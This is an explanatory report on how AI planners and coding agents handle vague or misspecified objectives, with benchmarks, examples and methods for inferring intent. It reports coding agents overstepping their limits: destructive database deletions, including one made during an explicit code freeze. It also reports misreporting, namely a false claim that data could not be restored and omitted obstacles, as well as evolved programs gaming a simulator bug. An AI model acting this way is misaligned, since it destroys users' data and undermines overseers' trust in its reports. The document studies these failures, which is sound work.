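These rewards came from research in simulators, and the racing game did not have to meet road-safety standards. Lenient penalties can also help with training. Under the CARLA reward, limiting the acceptable crash rate to one per 100,000 successful trips would require a collision penalty of about 100 million points. A car that is still learning crashes often, so under such a penalty it may simply learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the full penalty in the true reward but training with a separate, temporary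 reward whose collision penalty starts small and rises to the full value.

Knox and colleagues are also wary of the usual way of revising a reward, which is to train a car, watch it drive and adjust the weights until it drives well. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm, training time and roads used in the tuning. The experiments by Pan and colleagues described earlier support this concern, because a reward that seemed harmless with a small network sometimes failed with a larger one. Knox and colleagues do approve of changing the reward when the designer learns something new about good driving from a test.

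They propose expressing every outcome in money so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The convoy example also uses a common unit, converting a blocked evacuation road into minutes. Designers must still decide what to measure. If the reward increases with each metre of progress, a taxi that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

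### Feldt's aircraft-arresting controller

In 1997 the Swedish software researcher Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program that would bring landing aircraft to a stop. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls the brake pressure on the drums. Feldt used genetic programming, which tests many programs, keeps the best and recombines their parts.

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the objective penalises a program for stopping the aircraft too far along the runway and for putting too much force on the cable, the pilot or the aircraft's structure. For example, the critical stopping distance is 335 metres, and the pilot must not experience more than 2.8 g. A perfect program has a total penalty of zero. In *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998), each broken requirement carries a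 penalty of 1,000 units.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reports that Feldt expected the problem to take many generations to solve, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the aircraft or pilot, although the real force would have been enormous.

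Feldt's written objective was sound because it penalised excessive force, but the simulator measured that force incorrectly. In the terms used earlier, this is a factual error. Programs that triggered the overflow scored better, so evolution selected them, and the best-scoring programs came to rely on a rare error that would hardly affect an ordinary controller.

The score was too good for such a hard problem, which hinted that something was wrong. The published results from 1998 look more credible. The best of 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed about 1,299. Feldt warned that the evaluation environment must be free of errors, because every program depends on it. More tests in the same simulator would not have exposed the overflow, because they would have repeated the faulty calculation.

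### When does testing and revision work?

Revision worked best for ACAS X. The engineers changed the costs but judged each version by separate measures, such as collision risk and the number of reversals, and had TCAS as a baseline to improve on. If they had judged versions by total cost alone, they could have lowered the cost of a reversal and called the result an improvement. Many of the driving researchers also used separate performance measures, but did not clearly record which parts of the reward expressed the goal and which were added to help training.

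A revision can also create a new loophole. In another case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a researcher rewarded simulated creatures for the height of their centre of gravity, hoping they would learn to jump. Some evolved into tall, motionless towers. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures evolved a long pole that they flipped into the air as they fell. The new scores were up to nearly ten times better, and only watching the creatures revealed the trick. In a separate project, physicists twice obtained carbon structures that broke the laws of physics, the second time after repairing their model, and then gave up. The collection's cases were chosen because they were surprising, so they can't show how often revisions fail, but they do show that fixing one fault may leave another.

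In the successful cases, people with relevant knowledge also checked individual plans. Aviation experts could recognise an absurd series of instructions, and a clinician can see a hot spot on a dose map that the objective doesn't penalise. These problems could be caught before anyone was hurt because ACAS X was still in simulation and a radiotherapy plan can be reviewed on screen before treatment starts. An agent working directly on live software may act before anyone can check its plan.

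How often a task repeats also matters. Aircraft meet in similar ways every day, so fifteen months of work on one cost table can benefit millions of flights. Radiotherapy staff face a new patient each time, but they can revise a plan within minutes and reuse what they know about where hot spots appear. A staff that sends convoys every week could replay old deliveries, show the chosen routes to medical officers and add a penalty for blocking evacuation roads. For a single urgent order, the staff would have to spot the problem on the map before the trucks left.

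## How often do AI agents overstep a vague instruction?

Software teams increasingly let language model agents work directly on live systems, where each step of a plan takes effect immediately. In three widely reported incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent destroyed something its users wanted to keep. Researchers need controlled tests to measure how often agents overstep, because nobody counts the tasks that end without trouble.

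### Three incidents in live systems

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an API token, a credential that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database that customers depended on and the backups stored on the same volume. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old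 backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails.

Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab reports that the customer later got everything back. He agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete a database, and that the token gave access to far more than the work required. They disagree about why the token was so broad. Crane had created it to manage web domains, and he writes that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, and the company has since extended this to deletion commands sent by software.

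Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its rule against destructive actions nobody had requested. If that is accurate, part of the failure was a factual error about which systems shared the volume. But a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the action, because it may simply be a plausible account of the damage.

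The Replit incident shows how unreliable an agent's statements can be. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was testing Replit's coding agent on a system under a "code and action freeze", which forbids all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The Stack's coverage was less alarmed, since Masad had also said that users could restore a whole project with one click.

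Lemkin ordered a freeze, which is not a vague instruction because it leaves no action, target or scope open to interpretation. The agent broke an explicit limit, so clearer wording would probably not have helped.

The third incident interrupted an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system for 13 hours in December 2025. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error", namely misconfigured access controls, and said that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said that the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production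 systems. The newspaper also reported another incident involving AI tools, but Amazon denied that it had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Excessive permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. If the engineers asked for something like "fix the environment", deleting and rebuilding it would reach the requested end state, but with 13 hours of downtime. A convoy that blocks the evacuation road and then moves off satisfies "leave the road clear" in the same way. But neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources have made the instruction public, and Crane describes his only in general terms. So the PocketOS and Kiro incidents may have involved vague instructions, but the Replit incident did not.

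### UnderSpecBench

In July 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduced UnderSpecBench, which varies how vague an instruction is while keeping the task the same. It has 69 families of routine software operations, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They wrote one fully explicit instruction per family and produced the others by substituting phrases along three axes:

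- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully specified action to wording with little context.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
- **Potential damage** has two levels. The instruction places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 69 × 32 = 2,208 prompts in total. For the convoy, a vague target would be "the hospital" in a valley that has two hospitals.

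The agents worked in isolated copies of each environment and could act without approval. Afterwards, a program compared the environment with its original state and with a list of what the agent should and should not have changed. Every run in which an agent acted was classed as either a safe success or an overstep. In a safe success, the agent performed only the intended action. In an overstep, it acted on a wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than necessary.

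The researchers tested three models in five setups. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are the programs that connect a model to its tools.

| Setup | Acted | Overstepped, as a share of all scored runs | Overstepped, as a share of runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
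| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all scored runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives the higher range without mentioning that it covers only runs in which the agents acted, so readers could easily mistake it for a share of all runs.

The comparison between agents depends on whether overstepping is measured across all runs or only those in which the agent acted. Once they acted, Claude Code with Haiku and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 were equally likely to overstep. But DeepSeek-v4 acted much more often, so it overstepped in 46.3% of all its runs, compared with 27.0% for Haiku. DeepSeek-v4 also had the highest rate of safe success, 36.8% of all runs, so a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

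### Naming the target matters most

The next table pools runs from the five setups and includes only those in which the agent acted. Each cell gives the rate at the clearest (or least dangerous) level, then at the vaguest (or most dangerous). A run can count as both "wrong target" and "excessive scope".

| Axis | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
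| Intent | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Potential damage | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Part of the fall from 67.9% to 8.6% follows from the design. If four branches fit the description "the old one", an agent that picks one at random will be right a quarter of the time. It is more informative that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest target, compared with 70.9% of runs with a named one. Multiplying these rates by the share of actions that overstepped gives the share of all runs in which agents overstepped, which is about 23% with a named target and 54% with the vaguest. The researchers report from the logs that agents inferred a plausible object from what they found nearby and acted on it without checking.

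Vague intent did less harm, because an agent can often work out what to do with an object once it knows which one the user means.

The potential damage described in the instruction made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared one. This may be because only the wording changed, so an agent that judged the danger by inspecting the environment would have found the same files and services in both versions.

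The type of system mattered much more. On seven of the nine types, such as code repositories and build outputs, the agent had to change one bounded object and exceeded its scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, though the researchers regard the infrastructure figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate. Tasks of these last two types go through shared mechanisms, so a change meant for one service can affect others.

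When agents didn't act, they almost never refused outright. Haiku asked the user a question in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%. How often a model asked also depended on the program it ran in. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under Codex but only 10.5% under OpenCode.

Several features of the test limit how widely the headline rates apply. Four of the five setups used small models. The researchers also switched off confirmation, which many companies require for risky operations. Its protection may be modest, though, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Three quarters of the test prompts deliberately leave the target vague, so a team that always names the exact file or database should expect a rate closer to 23% than to 54% from the same agents.

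Even when the instruction uniquely named the target, 31.4% of actions exceeded the permitted scope. The convoy order is most like these runs because it names its target but leaves the scope open. However, some of these runs had vague intent, and the researchers accept that people could dispute the minimum necessary scope for a few tasks.

### How vague are ordinary instructions?

UnderSpecBench assigns vagueness by formula, so it can't measure how much people leave out when they write their own instructions. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap*, an October 2026 study, measured this for robot tasks. Its 50 participants wrote a total of 750 instructions for 15 demonstrated tasks.

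The researchers broke each task into single manipulations, each with an action, an object and a destination. Putting a banana and an apple in a bowl, for example, takes two manipulations, which have six parts in total. The instruction "put the fruit in the bowl" describes both manipulations with one phrase and covers all six parts. It states four of them directly (the action and the bowl, twice each) but leaves the listener to work out what "the fruit" includes.

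| | Tasks with one manipulation | Tasks with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 9.1 words | 15.8 words |
| Parts covered | 95% | 74% |
| Parts stated directly | 89% | 27% |
| Descriptions per manipulation | 1.00 | 0.21 |

People therefore leave out the most detail when a task is most complicated. They shortened instructions particularly when a pattern or purpose summed up the task, such as sorting objects by colour. People are likely to shorten a convoy order for the same reason, since "get the supplies to the field hospital" sums up hours of loading, driving and unloading.

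The researchers then tested what such omissions cost. They gave three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and words into robot movements, 120 simulated tasks and ran each instruction ten times. The strongest model, π0.5, succeeded as follows:

| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Every action, object and destination spelled out | 38.0% |
| Objects and destinations described by appearance or position | 35.2% |
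| Desired result stated instead of the action | 33.5% |
| Objects and destinations omitted | 26.9% |
| Only the intent stated | 22.8% |

On tasks where several manipulations could be described together, grouping them in one phrase also cut the success rate by 7.6 percentage points, and a collective description such as "all the yellow objects" cut it by 10.4.

Describing an object instead of naming it lowered these robots' scores by only 2.8 points, whereas most of the coding agents' actions went wrong when the target was vague. The descriptions in the robot study usually match only one thing that the camera can see, such as the bin on the left, so their brevity does little harm. In UnderSpecBench, several objects fit the phrase, and nothing in the environment shows which one the user means.

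These figures measure failure rather than overstepping. A robot that freezes when told to clear a table has failed, but it has probably done little damage. The robots also failed in 62% of attempts with fully explicit instructions, so unclear communication was far from the only cause of failure. The participants were also writing for another person, and they might have spelled out more for a machine, or less for an assistant they had worked with for months.

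### Frontier models in simulated workplaces

Newer and larger models overstep less often in their developers' tests. An OpenAI evaluation counts unintended outcomes such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too broadly. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, produced them 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 had less than half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. So models with broadly similar abilities can differ a good deal in how they handle a task's unstated limits.

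The percentages are relative, so their practical meaning depends on the starting rate. If GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 500 of 1,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra would do so in 55. If the older model did so in 50, the newer one would do so in five or six. A rate of five or six in 1,000 might be acceptable for office work, but not for deleting databases.

The improvement continued in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Such omissions matter when an instruction is vague, because users can't supply something if they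 don't know the agent lacked it. For example, a commander who is told only that the supplies arrived won't find out that the planned fuel was missing and the convoy used the ambulances' reserve.

Anthropic calls a similar problem "reckless" behavior. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, applies the term to ignoring explicit or common-sense safety limits. This includes both the broken freeze at Replit and the unrequested deletion at PocketOS. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best aligned model so far, but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more skilled model can do more harm when it goes wrong and may choose methods that people find hard to follow, and people have less reason to supervise it closely. A lower rate of overstepping therefore doesn't necessarily mean less damage. If a new agent oversteps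 a tenth as often as the old one but is given twenty times as many tasks, its users will see twice as many incidents.

### Did the agents misread the purpose?

An agent that deletes the wrong thing may have misunderstood what the user wanted, held a false belief about the system, or knowingly crossed a limit. UnderSpecBench scores the resulting changes, which can look the same in all three cases.

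*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how misleading the result can be. In a simulated office, an agent had to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open a conversation with Mark, but the click failed. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's message to Mike. Comparing the system before and after would show that the message went to the wrong person. But the agent had understood the instruction, which named the right person, and was mistaken about which conversation was open.

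Zhang and colleagues distinguish actions based on intentions the user never expressed from actions based on a misreading of the screen. To tell them apart, they freeze the situation just before a risky decision, ask the agent for its next action, and have another model judge that action against everything the agent had been told and had seen. Researchers could apply the same method to UnderSpecBench. An agent that listed the four branches that fit "the old one" and then picked one had found the ambiguity and guessed anyway, while an agent that looked at only one branch may never have detected it.

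These rates also don't reflect severity, since deleting a spare branch counts the same as deleting a company's only database. The tests don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work either, which depends on how vague users' instructions are and how often agents guess correctly. Hosting companies may already have some of this data. Railway now gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made by an agent, so it could count how many deletions they reverse and ask what instruction the agent had received.

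## Can a planner be told, infer or ask what was meant?

An agent that guesses which branch "the old one" refers to has settled on an objective before it deletes anything. At that point, the planner could learn what was meant if the person explained the purpose, or it could infer the purpose from other evidence or ask. In the convoy example, any of these can, in principle, lead to Route A.

The problem is harder when nobody has thought of the harm. Suppose the field hospital's water pipe runs just below the surface of Route A, where loaded trucks would crush it. The commander would consider that as bad as 300 extra minutes, which raises Route A's true total from 60 to 360 and makes Route C, at 150, the best choice. The map shows the pipe, so the planner has the correct facts. But the commander hasn't realized that the convoy would crush the pipe, and the planner's objective doesn't account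 for it.

### Commander's intent

Armies have the same difficulty with people. A subordinate may lose radio contact or find that the order no longer fits the situation. The US military addresses this with mission command, the subject of the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019). According to an older Army planning manual, commanders using this approach focus their orders on the purpose of an operation rather than on how to perform each task.

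Commander's intent is the short statement that carries this purpose. For the convoy, it might read:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the field hospital able to treat its patients and evacuate those it can't treat |
| Key tasks | Deliver the supplies; keep the evacuation road open to ambulances throughout; leave the ambulances' fuel alone |
| End state | Supplies at the hospital, evacuation road open, all ambulances fuelled |

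A planner can treat the key tasks as constraints, which rule out Routes B and C. The end state alone would rule out only Route C, because trucks on Route B could leave the evacuation road before the operation ended.

The purpose matters when the list of tasks turns out to be wrong or incomplete. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* describes it as the part of a mission that continues to guide action while the tasks change. For example, a driver who knew the purpose was to get blood to patients within 45 minutes might take Route B, even though this would break a key task.

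The purpose is also the only part of the statement that covers the water pipe. The commander can't list a task about a danger they haven't considered, but a driver who noticed the pipe would know that a hospital without water can't treat patients. A search program can use the purpose only if its model of the world links the pipe to the water and the water to the patients. A language model agent might make the connection by itself, although the best model in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test of unstated constraints passed fewer than half of the scenarios.

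### Battle management languages

A battle management language is a formal language for orders, designed so that each order has only one reading. Military simulation researchers began developing such languages around 2000, because simulated units can't interpret an officer's prose. An order typically fills a fixed set of fields with terms from an agreed vocabulary:

| Field | Convoy order |
|---|---|
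| Who | Transport platoon |
| What | Deliver supplies |
| Where | From the depot to the field hospital |
| When | Start now, arrive as soon as possible |
| Why | To enable the hospital to treat patients |

This removes the ambiguity that Freestone blames on ordinary language, but like PDDL, it can't supply what the officer forgot to specify. Software can check that the "why" field contains a valid term, but to act on that term, a planner also needs a model of what treating patients requires.

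Officers could keep writing in prose if software filled in the fields for them. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this idea with the board game Risk. The 230 participants placed troops on a map, scored six goals (such as "maximize battles") from −100 to 100, chose up to eight constraints, and then described their strategy in a paragraph. A small language model trained on the resulting 1,053 examples recovered the goals and constraints better than the average human interpreter. It also beat the ChatGPT of the time on 30 examples.

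The human result shows that people sometimes misread each other's intentions. But the model could choose only from the researchers' list of 190 possible constraints. If none of these concerns water pipes, even a perfect translation leaves out the pipe.

Exact instructions can also specify more than the user needs. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) describes a nurse who tells a robot to collect medication, go to room 1201 and hand the medication to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it still goes to the empty room first. The paper's interface removes steps that later steps already imply, then asks whether the user cares about each remaining action or only about its result. It also lets users relax the order of the steps. The same questions could help establish whether a commander's "take the valley road" is a requirement or just the route that came to mind.

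### Drones and agents as subordinates

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute wants to give machines a version of commander's intent. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he starts from the war in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators. He proposes loading each drone with key tasks and an end state before launch, so that it can continue without contact.

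In Corbett's fictional example, a jammed reconnaissance drone flies to a series of target areas and searches its camera images for enemy systems on a priority list. If it recognises one, it estimates the system's coordinates and flies back towards its operator until the link returns. Corbett writes that the technical parts exist, but no single military drone combines them. He adds that little research has addressed turning written military intent into tasks for a machine.

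Corbett concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest part of the intent to turn into instructions for a machine. As a result, the drone has a backup plan but no purpose to judge it by. If the situation changes in a way that the tasks don't cover, the drone has no basis for departing from them. In his example, Corbett limits the damage by giving the drone a task that doesn't involve firing a weapon, although the coordinates it sends would probably lead to a strike.

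Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that military leaders should treat AI agents as subordinates. They would place agents under human commanders, test them on real missions, tell them the commander's intent and keep humans responsible for all the risk. His evidence comes from a hobby project. Since 2023 he has run dozens of agents in his basement to look for underpriced AI hardware under his "commander's intent", even when he is unreachable. He says he learned through failure how to express that intent. This shows that one experienced person can make the method work on a cheap task where mistakes do little harm, but he does not compare it with ordinary instructions.

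The main objection is that intent works between people because they already share a great deal. An officer can act on a short statement of purpose because years of training supply the context it leaves out. The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* lists a common ethos and common tactical frameworks among the requirements of mission command, and quotes Army doctrine on the need for "mutual trust and shared understanding". Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, told a panel that mission command "really is a management of trust", C4ISRNET reported.

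The objection is strong against Corbett's drone, which has no such background, but weaker against a language model. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including military writing, so it doesn't need to be told that hospitals use water. Nichols proposes building trust in an agent by observing which missions it can do, much as an army certifies its soldiers.

His own examples show why that is difficult. In tests by the evaluation group METR, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who has seen an officer handle a hard mission can reasonably expect that officer to manage an easy one. That inference is unreliable with an agent, so an agent's success on ten convoys is weaker evidence about the eleventh than an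 officer's would be.

### Inverse reward design

If a person's account of the purpose is incomplete, the planner can treat it as a clue to what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a written reward function. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice designs a robot for lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot meets lava, which she never considered, it drives into it.

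A reward that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour on the lawns and paths Alice had in mind. Her failure to mention lava is therefore no evidence that she considers it safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they are thinking of:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights that the designer wrote and w* is the true set. M̃ is the environment the designer had in mind. The features φ(ξ) describe a route ξ, for example its minutes and whether it blocks a road, and the expectation E covers the routes a planner would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

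P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*)

Suppose a staff officer wrote "minimise minutes to arrival" with routine deliveries in mind, none of which came near the evacuation road or used ambulance fuel. Both features are then zero for every route in M̃, so their weights have no effect on the first formula. The planner learns that minutes matter, but its beliefs about the road and the fuel stay at the starting probabilities, P(w*).

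For example, those starting probabilities might give each harm a 5% chance of carrying the penalty the commander would assign it (200 for the road, 100 for the fuel) and a 95% chance of carrying no penalty.

| Route | Average cost | Worst plausible cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 |
| B | 55 | 245 |
| C | 55 | 150 |

A planner that minimised the average cost would still choose Route B or C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with one fixed set of weights. Their planner instead draws several possible sets, w₁, w₂ and so on, and picks the route whose worst result is best:

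ξ* = argmax over ξ of (min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ))

This picks Route A even though no one told the planner that the evacuation road matters. But "worst" depends on what counts as normal. In preliminary tests, the method worked best when the planner compared each option with typical behaviour in the designer's original environment, which for the convoy means a routine delivery.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids of dirt and grass, adding lava to 5% of the squares only after the reward was fixed. The cautious planner entered the lava less often than one that followed the reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the planner received only 50 raw sensor readings per square. It performed worse when a classifier had first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to find a weighted sum of features that explained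 behaviour planned on the labelled terrain, while also estimating how uncertain the weights were. The researchers chose the faulty rewards themselves, so the tests don't establish that real designers make the kind of mistakes the method assumes.

Alice's lava closely resembles the water pipe because she had never thought of lava, and this is the only method here that has succeeded experimentally on such a case. It works only if the planner's features include the pipe and at least one route has no unfamiliar features. If the pipe is missing from the features, Route A looks like a routine delivery and the trucks crush the pipe. If every route has an unfamiliar feature and the planner allows up to 200 minutes for any such feature, the worst-case costs become 260 for Route A, 245 for Route B and 250 for Route C. The routes then look about equally risky, so the written objective decides again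 and the planner picks Route B.

The same caution makes the planner avoid unfamiliar options even when they are better. A planner that had never seen a convoy cross a new bridge would avoid it, even if the bridge halved the journey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method can't recover a true reward that the starting probabilities exclude. They expect the planner's uncertainty to be most useful for choosing questions to ask the designer.

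### Inferring a goal from words and actions

People's behaviour is another source of evidence. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces an assistant called CLIPS that combines what people say with what they do. In one example, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out that it needs three of each.

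CLIPS models the person as someone who has a plan for both parties and mentions only a part of it. It keeps a list of possible goals with matching plans π, and updates their probabilities after every statement u and every human action a:

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) · ∏ P(u | π) · P(a | π)

A language model estimates P(u | π), the chance that someone with that plan would say those words, and a planning program estimates P(a | π). CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the calculation because it might otherwise infer from its own inaction so far that the person needed no help. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the remaining goals.

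For the convoy, suppose the planner starts with a 5% probability that the commander's goal includes evacuating patients. It then learns that the commander has ordered the ambulances to refuel and line up on the evacuation road. If this order has a 60% chance under the wider goal and a 10% chance under a goal of delivery alone, the probability of the wider goal rises to 24%:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

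Route A's expected cost is still 60, but Route C's has risen from 55 to 74 and Route B's from 55 to 93. The planner therefore switches to Route A in response to an order that wasn't addressed to it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with other methods and with 100 people in a puzzle game, where a player needs help with locked doors to reach one of four gems. The figures show how much probability each assigned to the player's true goal:

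| Method | Probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% |
| Human participants | 67% |
| The same method using words only | 55% |
| The same method using actions only | 31% |
| GPT-4V | 29% |

No method could reach 100%, because some problems fit several goals equally well. The GPT-4V result is dated, and the model saw only the final picture, while people watched an animation. The more lasting finding is that words and actions together were much more informative than either alone. In simulated household tasks, CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 63%, compared with 37% from words alone.

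CLIPS checks every goal on a fixed list, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when the list gets long. A commander who hasn't thought of the water pipe also acts exactly like one who doesn't care about it. If a planner using CLIPS has watched the commander send earlier convoys across the pipe in light vehicles, it will not only miss the harm but also count those trips as evidence that crossing is acceptable.

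Sikes and Sreedharan showed that language models recover missing goals poorly, and also tested whether asking questions helps. None of the models asked any on their own, even though they had incomplete goals and conflicting information. The researchers then told three of the models to ask questions, and had another language model answer in the person's place.

With one wording of the prompt, asking questions helped Gemma-4-26B name exactly the right goals in 47% of block-stacking problems, up from 11%. But on problems about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 43% to 32%. With the other wording, Qwen did worse in four of the five domains after asking questions, and a prompt without questions gave the best results overall. One likely reason is that the models started including too many goals. The share of Qwen's answers containing goals that the person didn't have rose from 11% to 36%.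 The simulated person also gave some wrong answers, such as saying that the incomplete list of goals was complete, a mistake that a real commander can also make.

### KnowNo: asking when several actions are plausible

A planner that asks about everything is useless, and one that never asks will sometimes guess badly. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo to set the balance. If someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which. KnowNo decides in four steps:

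1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then proposes four possible actions. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to measure how far to trust a model's scores. The researchers collect N scenarios with known correct answers. For each, they calculate κ = 1 − (the model's score for the correct answer), so κ is large when the model was wrong or unsure. They sort these values and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, called q̂, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept. The system then keeps every option that scores at least 1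 − q̂.

Suppose a staff has 19 past convoy orders and accepts a failure rate of 10%. The system uses the 18th smallest κ, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. Here that κ is 0.8, so the system keeps options scoring at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the model gives Route B 0.5, Route A 0.35, Route C 0.1 and "not listed" 0.05, the planner asks the commander to choose between Routes A and B. If the model had given Route B 0.9, only Route B would have met the threshold, and the planner would have sent the trucks without asking.

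The method guarantees that the set C(x) of remaining options contains the correct one, y, at least as often as the user demands:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

If people always pick the correct option when asked, the robot chooses correctly at the same rate. Ren and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with several steps by using the lowest score in each sequence. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because a worse model produces larger sets and the robot asks more questions. In the kitchen test below, replacing the original model with GPT-3.5 raised the rate of questions from 67% to 86%.

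| Test with a real robot | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food by preference (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Tasks in an office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

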